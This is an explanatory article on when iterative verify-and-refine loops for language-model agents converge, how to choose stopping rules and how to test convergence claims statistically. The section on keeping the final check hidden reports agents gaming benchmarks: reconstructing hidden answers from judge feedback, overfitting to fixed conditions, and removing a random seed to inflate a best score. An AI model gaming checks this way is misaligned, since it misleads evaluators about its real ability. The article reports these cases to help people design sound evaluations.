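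A standard argument fills this gap. A strongly convex function curves upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least some μ above zero. In one dimension, a gradient step multiplies the small distance between two points by |1 − η × curvature|. The curvature lies between μ and *L*, so this factor is always less than 1 if η is below 2/*L*. With μ = 1, *L* = 4 and η = 0.4, the factor is at most 0.6, but the inequality in the proof gives 2.6. That inequality is too weak to prove the result because it adds the two changes as if they always pushed the points apart, when on a bowl they pull the points together.

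The repaired algebra proves the well-known result that gradient descent converges on a bowl-shaped function. It doesn't show that a language model performs gradient descent when it rewrites a contract. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, receives a prompt and writes text. Xu and colleagues describe η as "implicitly controlled by the prompt intensity", so nobody can check that it is below 2/*L*. They also give no evidence that the risk function is bowl-shaped, and another theorem in the same paper requires the risk landscape to be non-convex. A non-convex landscape can still contain a local bowl, but then the proof covers only contracts that start inside it, and there may be other bowls with other fixed points.

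Even under these assumptions, the fixed point would be where the slope of the risk is zero, and the risk itself need not be zero there. The measured risk resolution rate also leveled off below 100%, averaging 74.2% after one round, 82.1% after two, and 84.2% after both three and eight. GPT-5 judges whether each known risk is gone, and the formula for the rate multiplies each success by GPT-5's confidence. Part of the 16-point shortfall may therefore come from confidence scores below 100% rather than unresolved risks. These rates are also averages over many contracts, so individual contracts may have kept changing.

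### Measuring drift in paraphrasing and negation

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) measures only a model's outputs and makes no assumptions about its internals. The method converts each output into an embedding, then adjusts the similarity scores between embeddings to match human judgements. Local similarity compares an output with the previous one, and global similarity compares it with the starting text. A cluster is a run of consecutive outputs that, apart from a few outliers, stay close to their neighbours and to a common centre.

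The experiment ran two prompts for 50 rounds each on one sentence about music, using one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The first prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. The second was to summarize the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way.

| | Paraphrasing | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Local similarity | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
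| Global similarity | levels off near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters | one to five, depending on the allowed spread | none |

The difference follows from the instructions, because a model that paraphrases well stays close to the previous sentence, but to negate well it has to move far from that sentence every time.

Tacheny's experiment didn't test whether the paraphrasing loop is contractive, as the paper calls it, because it used only one starting sentence. A test would start from two different sentences and check whether the outputs move closer together. The evidence that the outputs became more tightly packed over time is also mixed. At the middle setting, the spread fell from 0.177 in the first cluster to 0.150 in the second. At the strictest setting, the spreads of the five successive clusters were 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, although the paper describes the spread as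 steadily decreasing at every setting.

The paraphrasing loop also failed to preserve the original sentence's meaning, as the prompt required. The original was about music connecting people "across cultures and generations". By round 14 the sentence no longer mentioned generations, and by round 20 it was about emotion. In round 50, it was about music fostering connections "across cultures and time zones". The final sentence had a different meaning from the original, even though every step was small and the global similarity levelled off.

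The negation loop was more regular than one would infer from its scores. From round 20 to round 50, the sentences describe reality as fixed or orderly in odd rounds and as subjective or chaotic in even rounds. The method misses this alternation because it clusters only consecutive outputs that resemble each other. Comparing each output with the one from two rounds earlier would probably have revealed it.

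Such measurements are useful for finding out what a loop is doing:

- If the local similarity is close to 1 while the checker still rejects the work, the agent is probably stuck and needs different feedback or a fresh start.
- If outputs resemble those from two or three rounds earlier, the agent may be switching between two fixes that undo each other.
- If the global similarity keeps falling during a task that calls for small corrections, the agent may be rewriting parts that were already correct.

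Tacheny tested only short sentences and a single model, so users would have to find their own thresholds. For code, comparing the behaviour of successive versions makes more sense than comparing their wording. An agent could run each version of the date parser on the same thousand strings and count how many results changed. If none changed for three rounds, the parser's behaviour has probably settled, but all of those versions may still misread 03/04/2025 as the fourth of March.

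## Choosing when to stop and which version to return

A verify-and-refine loop needs one rule for when to stop and another for which version to return. Many loops return the latest version, which can discard correct work from an earlier round. The common stopping rules differ in how much information they need.

| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | A counter or clock that the model can't change | The loop halts |
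| First acceptance | A checker | The returned work passed one check |
| Several acceptances | A checker whose errors vary from one run to the next | The returned work passed several checks in a row |
| No further change | A measure of the distance between versions | The last few versions were similar |
| No further findings | A reviewer that lists faults | The last review or reviews listed none |
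| Estimated gain | Estimates of *f*, *g*, *r* and *d* | One more revision has no expected benefit, if the estimates are right |

Only the cap is certain to take effect, so every other rule needs a cap as well.

### Why every loop needs a hard cap

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for agent programs that could run forever. They define an infinite agentic loop as a cycle in a program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly actions without an effective limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's source code without running it:

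1. It translates the code into a common description of loops, model and tool calls, stored data and limits. Developers build agents with many different libraries, and the tool covers eight of them.
2. It joins these elements into a graph and finds cycles that contain costly actions or make the stored history grow.
3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
4. A language model screens out candidates that the code shows to be harmless.

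In 6,549 public Python projects, the first three steps found 340 candidates. The language model reduced these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects (0.7%). They found seven more that the tool had missed when they reviewed alerts from two other methods. The 68 are faults in the code, not records of agents that ran forever.

The most common fault was a retry loop without a limit (17 cases), followed by unlimited tool calls (16) and unlimited conversations between agents (14). A project called LiteRAG repeatedly requests a plan from a model until it receives one that it can parse and accept. It ignores parsing errors and doesn't count attempts, so it would send the same request forever to a model that always replied in the wrong format. When a model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation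 and calls the model again, so each call is longer and more expensive than the last.

In 26 of the 68 cases, the loop ends only if the model produces a certain kind of output, such as a reply without a tool call. Adding a limit may not fix this. If the date-parsing agent were limited to 20 tool calls per revision, it could still make an unlimited number of revisions. Nested limits multiply, so five rounds of up to three revision attempts, with up to 20 tool calls per attempt, allow 300 calls.

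Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, running time and the size of the stored history. *3DCodeVerse* (2026) describes a system that builds 3D scenes by writing code. The system stops after four refinement rounds or 60 minutes, or earlier if it has resolved every check or a round leaves the code unchanged. It records how much money it spends but sets no spending limit.

No single cap on the number of rounds suits every task. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) measured the share of problems that at least one of several runs solved. In some settings this share peaked and then fell with further rounds, and harder problems took more rounds to peak. A cap that suits easy problems would therefore stop work on hard ones too early, and raising it could make results on the easy ones worse.

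### Stopping on acceptance

The loop should stop at the first acceptance if the checker is perfect. When the checker is imperfect, this rule may return incorrect work, and how often it does depends on the false acceptance rate and on how often the model produces correct work. The rule can also fail to stop the loop. In one version of Shrivastava's experiment, the loop was supposed to end when the critic approved a draft, but it ran to the six-round limit on all 60 questions.

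Requiring several acceptances makes a false acceptance less likely. *VeriMath* (2026) describes a system that writes mathematics questions for school assessments and accepts a question only after it passes three checks in a row. After a failed check, the model rewrites the question and the count returns to zero. If the model reaches the rewrite limit, the system rejects the question instead of returning its latest version.

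Suppose the checker has *f* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1 and its errors are independent. An incorrect question passes three checks in a row 2.7% of the time. If the model produces ten incorrect versions, the chance that at least one passes all three checks rises to 24%, so the limit on rewrites also limits false acceptances. If the checker tends to repeat its mistakes, both figures are higher.

Extra checks also put correct work at risk. A correct question fails at least one of three checks 27% of the time, and the failure triggers a rewrite that may break it. With *d* = 0.3, this first unnecessary rewrite breaks 8% of correct questions, compared with 3% if there is only one check.

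### Stopping when the work stops changing

A loop can also stop when successive versions are nearly the same. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) studied models that repeatedly refined scientific text. The changes between versions shrank quickly at first, then levelled off at a small, non-zero size. The paper suggests stopping once the change stays below a threshold for several rounds. If the threshold is below the size at which changes level off, this rule may never stop the loop. The text also drifted towards the model's preferred style, so a draft that has nearly stopped changing isn't necessarily better.

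Shrivastava measured how much this kind of rule saves by applying several stopping rules to the same six drafts for each question. A model judge scored each draft's quality from 0 to 1, and the sixth drafts averaged 0.670.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality score, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the draft stops changing | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
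| Always three rounds | 3 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| Also stop on approval or when the score stops rising | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Choose the best-scoring round afterwards | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

Stopping once the draft no longer changed used 38% fewer tokens at a similar average quality, but always stopping after three rounds saved even more. The rule that also tracked the score used more than twice as many tokens as the full six rounds, because it called the judge in every round.

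A single draft scored slightly higher than six. The difference could be due to chance, but the data were enough to rule out a loss of more than 0.02 from using one draft. They were not enough to rule out a loss that large for the 38% saving. The answers were short, and Shrivastava notes that one draft was often sufficient. Longer tasks might benefit more from revision.

The last row describes an oracle, a rule that uses information a real loop wouldn't have. It picks the round with the highest score, for a gain of 0.115. Noise could explain nearly all of this gain, because the same noisy score was used to choose the draft and to measure the improvement. If the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest-scoring of six equally good drafts would raise the score by 0.114 on average. A fairer test would choose the draft with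 one judge and measure its quality with another, or with human graders.

### Stopping when a reviewer finds nothing more

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) reports that an agent made a large change to a coding tool of about 718,000 lines, auditing its own work until it found nothing more to correct. Closing a panel in the tool used to end the request running in it. The agent had to keep the request running and restore the display when the user reopened the panel. No existing test covered this behaviour, and no person reviewed the code.

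The agent, AICode, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It first wrote a specification and then audited it against the existing code in 14 rounds, making about 85 corrections. (The records for five rounds were incomplete, so Abenhaïm estimated five corrections for each.) The last of these rounds found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the specification. The agent then wrote the code and audited it against the specification in 17 more rounds, making 116 corrections:

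```
10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0
```

The work stopped after two rounds without findings. Abenhaïm had not set this stopping rule in advance. The agent made about 201 corrections across all 31 rounds, and the whole change took three days and cost $2,430.

A single audit that finds few faults can be an unreliable reason to stop. The fifth audit of the code found only two, but the next ten found 62 more. Two audits that find nothing are stronger evidence than one that no faults remain, provided that the reviewer can recognise any that do. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of noticing a particular fault, two audits both miss it 25% of the time. But if the agent misunderstands part of the task, it may miss the resulting fault every time.

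Each audit ran in a fresh session, which keeps one session's reasoning from influencing the next. But the same agent wrote the specification and the code and judged whether they matched. Nobody independently confirmed that the 201 corrections fixed real faults. Replying to a reader in an online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm acknowledged not knowing whether the agent had made the right choice where the request was ambiguous.

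Some evidence from outside the self-audits suggested that the software worked. The project's existing tests still passed, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in the first manual run or in about 30 later sessions. Even if those sessions were independent and typical, they could have missed a fault that appears in up to one session in ten. Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent, and the paper describes a single project with no comparison. It shows that repeated self-audits can accompany a successful result, but not how often work that passes them is correct.

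### Stopping when another revision is unlikely to help

The rules so far don't estimate whether another revision is worth making. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models and found that each extra round improved the output less, while the cost per round stayed about the same. Under those conditions, the best policy uses the same threshold in every round. In the paper's experiments, this policy consistently did better than running a fixed number of rounds.

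Wu and colleagues propose a rule for loops in which both the checker and the revisions can make mistakes. Their rule, VRR-Stop, tracks *b*, the probability that the current version is correct, given the results so far. It starts with the share of first drafts that are correct in a labelled sample. Each round then has these steps:

1. The checker judges the current version *M* times, and *S* of those votes accept it. The experiments used eight votes.
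2. The rule updates *b*. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the version is correct by (1 − *g*)/*f*, and each rejection multiplies them by *g*/(1 − *f*).
3. The rule calculates the expected gain from one more revision, (1 − *b*)*r* − *bd*. This is the chance of repairing incorrect work minus the chance of breaking correct work.
4. If the gain is zero or negative, the loop stops and returns the current version. This happens once *b* reaches *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is also the long-run share of correct work under constant revision.
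5. Otherwise, the model revises the work, *b* becomes (1 − *d*)*b* + *r*(1 − *b*), and the next round starts from that value.

The update in step 2 is:

```
new odds = old odds × ((1 − g)/f)^S × (g/(1 − f))^(M − S)
```

For example, in one run the model gave the correct answer to a billing problem, 75 dollars, but only four of the eight votes were to accept it. The average rates in that experiment were *f* = 0.364, *g* = 0.177, *r* = 0.320 and *d* = 0.786, and 70% of first answers were correct. At these rates, the loop should stop once *b* reaches 0.320/1.106, or 28.9%.

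The starting odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Each acceptance multiplies them by 2.26, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.278. After four acceptances and four rejections, the odds are 0.37, so *b* is 26.8%. The expected gain is 0.732 × 0.320 − 0.268 × 0.786, or 0.024, which is just above zero, so under the rule, the agent should revise.

In the recorded run, the revision wrongly changed the answer to 40 dollars, and six of eight votes accepted it. The rule would have put *b* at 29.2% before those votes and 81% after, and would have returned the wrong answer. If one more vote had accepted the original answer, *b* would have been 75% and the loop would have returned 75 dollars.

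The number of votes needed depends on the revision step as well as the checker. In a more favourable setting, the same model had *r* = 0.423 and *d* = 0.020, so the loop should stop only once *b* reaches 95.5%. With that setting's rates, this takes seven acceptances out of eight, compared with five in the billing example.

If a small gain doesn't justify another revision, a user can require a minimum gain τ. The loop then stops once *b* reaches (*r* − τ)/(*r* + *d*). With *r* = 0.30 and *d* = 0.05, requiring a gain of at least two percentage points lowers the stopping threshold from 85.7% to 80%.

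### How VRR-Stop performed

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on small models from 2024 or earlier. In the stress settings, they changed a number or condition in the copy of the problem that the model received for revision, while the checker still used the original. In the billing problem, for example, "every 10 minutes" became "every 17 minutes", so a revision that correctly solved the altered problem gave the wrong answer to the original.

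The table shows the percentage of returned answers that were correct. "Five forced revisions" means the model revised its work five times regardless of the votes. The last column shows results for a fallback rule that keeps the existing version unless a new one wins by a margin.

| Model and task | No revision | Five forced revisions | VRR-Stop | Best version, with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
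| Qwen2.5-3B, maths, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral-7B, maths, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single tool calls | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

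In the stress setting with Qwen2.5-3B, VRR-Stop beat five forced revisions by 60.6 percentage points, but those revisions worked from an altered problem and ignored the checker. A fairer comparison is with no revision. VRR-Stop was 2.2 points better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to +4.8, so the difference could be due to chance. Simply stopping when more than half of the votes accepted the work gave 69.0%.

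In the favourable setting, where the model revised from the true problem, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. VRR-Stop achieved most of that improvement but stopped too early on some problems. A user who saw only the stress results might wrongly conclude that the model should never revise.

VRR-Stop depends on estimates of all four rates. It estimates *r* and *d* from up to 300 labelled pairs of drafts and revisions. It estimates *f* and *g* without labels by assuming that the vote counts come from two groups of answers, correct ones that the checker usually accepts and incorrect ones that it usually rejects. This works only if the checker votes differently on correct and incorrect answers.

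Llama-3-8B barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones when used as the checker. It accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of incorrect ones, so its discrimination *J* was only 0.03. VRR-Stop estimated *g*, the share of correct answers the checker rejects, at 0.077 when the true value was 0.609. It therefore treated rejections as strong evidence that an answer was wrong, so it kept revising correct answers, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. The estimate of *g* was further from the truth with 300 examples than with 120 (0.27), but labelled answers would have revealed the problem.

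An error in the estimates matters only if it changes the decision to stop or revise. In the Qwen2.5-3B stress setting, the estimate of *f* was too low by 0.19, but VRR-Stop did better than a version that used the true rates (72.2% versus 69.4%), possibly because underestimating *f* gives each acceptance more weight. Four acceptances out of eight would then put *b* at about 71% instead of 27%, so the loop would not revise the answer.

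The Mistral-7B results suggest that the votes violated the rule's assumption of independence. With the true rates, the rule would revise a first answer only if it got three or fewer accepting votes out of eight. If the votes were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 correct answers would get so few. Yet accuracy with the true rates was 46.7%, four points lower than without revision, so revision must have turned at least 12 of the 152 correct first answers into wrong ones. The checker probably rejected some correct answers almost every time it checked them.

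The rates can also change during a run. In the favourable setting, *r* fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth. If *d* stayed at 0.02, the stopping threshold would fall from about 95% to 62%, but a rule based on first-round estimates would keep using 95%. In another test, Wu and colleagues began altering the problem in round three. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two revisions, then fell to 12% by round six. VRR-Stop achieved 69.3% because it relied on first-round rates, which were measured before the change.

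### Keeping the best version

VRR-Stop always returns the current version, so if a revision breaks correct work, the work stays broken unless a later revision repairs it. A loop that saves every version can go back to an earlier one. With a perfect checker, a bad revision would then waste only the time and money spent on it.

*VERAS* (2026) uses this approach for programs that solve planning problems. The system saves its current best program and replaces it only with one that has no more structural faults or detected constraint violations. If the system rejects a replacement, the next revision starts from the saved program. The system returns the saved program at the end. The saved program therefore never gets worse on the checks the system uses, although it can get worse in ways they don't cover.

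The checker must be able to rank the versions. Suppose the date-parsing agent first writes a correct parser and then replaces it with the month-first parser with the fallback. Both pass all three tests, so the results don't show which is better. A rule that keeps the earlier version in a tie returns the correct parser, but only because it came first. With the mistyped Christmas Day test, a correct parser passes only two tests, so a rule that keeps the version with the best results can replace it with an incorrect one that passes all three.

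Wu and colleagues' fallback rule, VRR-Guard, makes such replacements harder by keeping the first version unless a later one receives at least five more acceptances out of eight than the first. In the Llama-3-8B stress setting, correct answers received 3.1 acceptances on average and incorrect ones 2.9. Choosing the version with the most acceptances was therefore close to choosing at random, and only 34.3% of the returned answers were correct. With VRR-Guard, 79.3% were correct, almost the same as with no revision.

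Wu and colleagues prove a limit on how often this rule replaces a correct version with an incorrect one. If the votes are independent and *J* is not negative, the chance in any one comparison is at most:

```
exp(−(M × J + margin)² / (2M))
```

The bound for Llama-3-8B is 18%, and the exact chance under the same assumptions is 0.6%. Nearly all of this protection comes from the margin, because *M* × *J* is only 0.24. The checker adds much more protection for Qwen2.5-3B in the stress setting, where the exact chance is about 6 in a million.

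A large margin also blocks good revisions. With eight votes and a margin of five, a new version can replace the old one only if the old one received three acceptances or fewer. An incorrect answer with four acceptances would stay even if its correct replacement received all eight. This is why VRR-Guard reached only 81.0% in the favourable setting, compared with 87.5% for five forced revisions. The researchers also chose the margin of five using the same seven settings in the table, so it may work less well on new tasks.

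If the loop can't rank its versions, which one it returns matters even more. In the Qwen2.5-3B stress setting, returning the first version that a majority of votes accepted gave 69.0% correct answers, while returning the last such version gave 50.4%. The later versions had been through more harmful revisions. The later version could be the better choice where revisions usually help.

### A decision procedure

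1. Set limits on rounds, time and spending in ordinary code around the whole loop, where the model cannot change them. Save every version.
2. Before relying on the loop, run it on sample tasks and have a reliable source label the drafts and revisions. Use the labels to estimate *f*, *g*, *r* and *d*.
3. If the checker gives the same verdict every time and rarely accepts incorrect work in the sample, stop at the first acceptance. If its verdicts vary, choose the number of checks and the required number of acceptances that work best on the sample.
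4. After a rejection, revise only if the expected gain is worth the cost. Otherwise try again from the original prompt, or stop if the checker can't reliably recognise a better attempt.
5. If the work stops changing but the checker still rejects it, change the feedback or start afresh. If a reviewer runs out of findings, test the work in a way that doesn't depend on that reviewer.
6. If the limits run out, return the highest-ranked version only if the checker ranked versions well on the sample. If it didn't, return the first draft, unless the sample shows that revisions usually help. In either case, label the work "not accepted".

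## How to test a convergence claim on a black-box model

A user who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies has to judge a convergence claim from recorded runs. From these, the user can measure how often the loop produces correct work within a fixed number of rounds, but can't establish that it would always succeed eventually, because that claim also covers rounds nobody has run.

### What a finite test cannot settle

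Suppose the agent makes 100 fresh attempts at a task and all of them fail. If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 1%, this happens 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish a *p* of 1% from zero. They do put *p* below 3.0% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 straight failures the limit would be 0.3%, but no number of failures brings it down to zero.

One correct attempt shows that *p* is above zero for that task, but it doesn't show this for other tasks. If the loop keeps its history, the chance of success could still shrink in later rounds.

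Every test has to stop at some point, which leaves some unfinished runs that might have succeeded with more rounds. Suppose the chance of success in each round, *p*, is 0.2 and each run stops after five rounds. The runs that succeed take 2.6 rounds on average, but the true mean is 5, because the average leaves out the slow runs. Counting each unfinished run as five rounds gives 3.4, which is still too low. If *p* is the same in every round, it can be estimated correctly by dividing the number of successes by the total number of rounds, including those in unfinished runs. In 100 such runs, about 67 successes in 336 rounds give 0.2, so the estimated mean is 1/0.2, or 5 rounds.

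Runs may also stop at different points. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed in round one, an outage then stops 40 of the other 80, and 10 of the remaining 40 succeed in round two. There are three ways to calculate the share that succeeds within two rounds:

- Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives 30 out of 100, or 30%.
- Leaving them out gives 30 out of 60, or 50%.
- Working round by round gives 40%. In round one, 80% of runs were unsuccessful, and in round two 75% of those still running were, so 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% remain unsolved.

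The third answer, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is right if the outage was unrelated to how the runs were going. It would be wrong if a user had stopped the 40 runs because they looked hopeless.

Such interruptions are common in long runs. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, tested agents on 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each. Runs with GPT-5.4 had many more server and connection failures than runs with GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours, so some GPT-5.4 results come from fewer than the planned three runs.

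### A claim that a test can support

A testable version of the claim is "For at least 90% of tasks of this kind, the loop returns correct work within ten rounds, at 95% confidence." Each run then either passes or fails. A run fails if it is unfinished after round ten, even if it would have succeeded later, or if it ends with the checker accepting incorrect work.

The 95% means that if the true share were below 90%, the loop would pass the test no more than 5% of the time.

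If *n* runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate *u* that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

```
(1 − u)^n = 0.05
```

After 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, *u*, is still 9.5%. Lowering *u* to 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. For *n* such runs, *u* is about 3/*n*.

The test can allow a few failures if it includes more tasks. The table shows how many tasks it needs at 95% confidence, with one run per task.

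| Claimed share correct | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a column before starting. Someone who plans for 29 tasks, sees one failure and then extends the test to 46 gives the loop a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of a false result above 5%.

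Small tests also fail many loops that meet the claim. A loop that succeeds on 95% of tasks exceeds the claimed 90%, but it has only a 23% chance of completing 29 tasks without a failure. It would have about an 80% chance of passing a test with 200 tasks and up to 12 failures allowed.

### More runs per task or more tasks

These sample sizes assume a different, randomly chosen task for each run. If the agent repairs the date parser correctly in all 300 runs, the loop almost certainly succeeds on that task at least 99% of the time, but those runs don't show whether it can repair a currency converter.

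Suppose *p* is 0.5 on half of a user's tasks and 0.05 on the other half, and the loop allows up to ten fresh attempts per task. It solves 99.9% of the easier tasks and 40% of the harder ones, or 70% overall. The standard error is the typical distance between a test's estimate and the true 70%.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 8.4 points |
| 30 tasks, ten runs each | 300 | 5.8 points |
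| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 2.6 points |

Running each task several times is the only way to see how much the chance of success differs from task to task, but repeating the same 30 tasks can't correct for a sample that happens to contain too many easy ones. A reasonable compromise is to run most tasks once and a random subset many times.

The tasks must also come from the range that the claim covers. Three hundred bugs from one company's software can support a claim about that software, but not about software in general.

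### Why success per round can fall when nothing gets worse

The success rate can fall from round to round simply because the loop solves the easier tasks first. The table shows how steeply it falls for the mix of tasks above when every attempt is a fresh one.

| Round | Tasks still unsolved at the start | Easier tasks among them | Success rate in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 27.5% |
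| 2 | 72.5% | 34% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 13% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 40.3% | 4% | 6.7% |

After five rounds, the success rate has fallen from 27.5% to 6.7%, although *p* has stayed the same on every task. A real decline in *p* could produce the same figures, so the tester needs a comparison on the same tasks. One way is to save every unfinished run after round five and split it into two branches. One branch continues with the loop's next round, and the other makes a fresh attempt from the original prompt. Both branches use the same hard tasks, so a difference in their success rates can't come from the mix of tasks. If both succeed 6.7% of the time, the loop's history has done no measurable harm. If the fresh attempts succeed 6.7% of the time and the continued runs only 2%, continuing has become worse than starting again.

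A third branch can keep the latest code but clear the conversation. If it does as well as a fresh attempt, the problem was the conversation. If it does as badly as the continued run, the problem was probably the code.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6.7% and 2%, a test needs roughly 300 unfinished runs, which means starting about 750. Larger effects need fewer runs.

Averages can also make progress look smoother than it is. In *EdgeBench*, the average of the best scores so far followed an S-shaped curve almost exactly, and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point on a 100-point scale. Individual tasks had long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks. The curve is useful for forecasting the average over many tasks, but not for predicting whether a single stuck run will succeed.

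### How much identical runs vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each inside two different surrounding programs and at two temperature settings, one of which was always zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 bugs, for a total of 60,000 runs.

Temperature zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation between repeated scores was the same as at the higher temperature in two of the six comparisons and larger in the other four. The widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, occurred at temperature zero. The setting also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

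The study's introduction reports gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between best-case performance (success in at least one of several attempts) and worst-case performance (success in all of them). The results section gives the same 24.9 points as the largest gain from one attempt to five. The results section must be right, because the best-to-worst gaps are larger. The model DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 52.9% of the bugs at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, a gap of 37.4 points. A company could advertise the first figure to a user who needs the second.

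Small differences between agents therefore require repeated tests. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference in average score, the number of full benchmark runs needed for each agent is about:

```
n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²
```

The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of all 500 tasks per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. On a benchmark of 50 similar tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 87 runs per agent.

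The formula covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. If the 500 bugs are a random sample of a larger set, averaging unlimited runs of DeepSWE-preview would still leave a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of bugs. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 bugs, but a new set of bugs might give a different result.

### Changes outside the user's control

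On a hosted service, the same model name may refer to different versions over time. The provider can also change how it runs the model or what instructions it adds, and users would see this only in the results. If any of these changes happens during a test, the success rate before it doesn't predict the rate after it.

Settings that reports often leave out can affect results more than the differences people are trying to measure. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the bugs with one surrounding program and 34.9% with the other. The programs differed in several ways, including their limits on tool calls, which were 500 for the first and 100 for the second. *EdgeBench* compared Claude Opus 4.8 with context windows of one million and 200,000 tokens on 42 tasks. With the larger window, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points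 higher after twelve.

Users should choose a dated model version if the provider offers one, and record every setting they can see. They can also repeat a fixed set of reference tasks during the test to check whether the model has changed, although this detects only large changes. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 50% to 20% takes about 40 attempts before the change and 40 after it, while detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes nearly 400 before and 400 after.

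When comparing two methods, it helps to alternate between them. If the user runs the loop on Monday and fresh retries on Thursday, a change to the model on Wednesday could look like a difference between the methods. If the user instead runs both methods on each task within the same hour, once each, most changes affect both equally.

### Fresh retries at equal cost

A loop can solve more tasks with more rounds simply because it has more chances. To show that revision itself helps, the tester has to compare it with fresh retries that use the same budget.

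A loop can cost more than the same number of fresh attempts because the model rereads the growing history each round. If each round adds 10,000 tokens, the model reads 10,000 tokens in the first round and 100,000 in the tenth, for a total of 550,000. The same money would pay for 55 fresh attempts, ignoring any discount for text the provider has stored from earlier calls. On a task where each fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of 55 succeeds 94% of the time. A loop that succeeds 60% of the time within ten rounds would therefore do better than ten fresh attempts but worse than the 55 that cost the same.

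*EdgeBench* held total time equal. On each of 17 tasks, it compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best separate attempts averaged 36.1. The agent therefore gained something from its earlier work, unlike the models that did worse when their context contained failed drafts.

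The result comes from one model and one attempt length. With only 17 tasks, gains of 40 points on three of them would account for the whole difference. The scores also give partial credit, so they don't show how often either method met a fixed requirement. Even with equal time, one method may cost more because it may use more tokens per hour.

### Keeping the final check hidden

The final score should come from a check that the loop has never used, because agents can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. Hiding the test files isn't enough if the agent still receives detailed results from them.

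*EdgeBench* reports that, while its tasks were being built, an agent reconstructed the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics problem after more than 400 submissions, using the error size the judge returned for each case. Its lookup table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. Another agent had to make a simulated robot walk, and the judge always used the same random starting conditions. One controller scored 301.5 under those conditions but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials.

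Another agent, playing the game NetHack, exploited the fact that only its best score counted. It removed a fixed random seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, after recognising that more variable scores gave it a better chance of a lucky one. Its 311 submissions averaged 484, and the best scored 1,501. Rerunning the best version on new games would show how much of that score was luck.

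The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks. In the final benchmark, the agents still receive some feedback from the hidden judge, so the scores are not strictly a final check. For a convergence test, the hidden check should run once, after the loop has returned its work, and nothing from it should go back to the agent.

### A protocol

1. Write down the requirement, the kind of tasks the claim covers, the number of rounds and the share that must be correct. Choose the number of tasks and the failures allowed from these.
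2. Fix the model version, prompts, tools, checker and budget. Develop the loop on other tasks first.
3. Draw the test tasks at random from the range that the claim covers. Don't replace a task because the agent fails on it.
4. Run the loop and fresh retries on every task, alternating between them and giving both the same budget.
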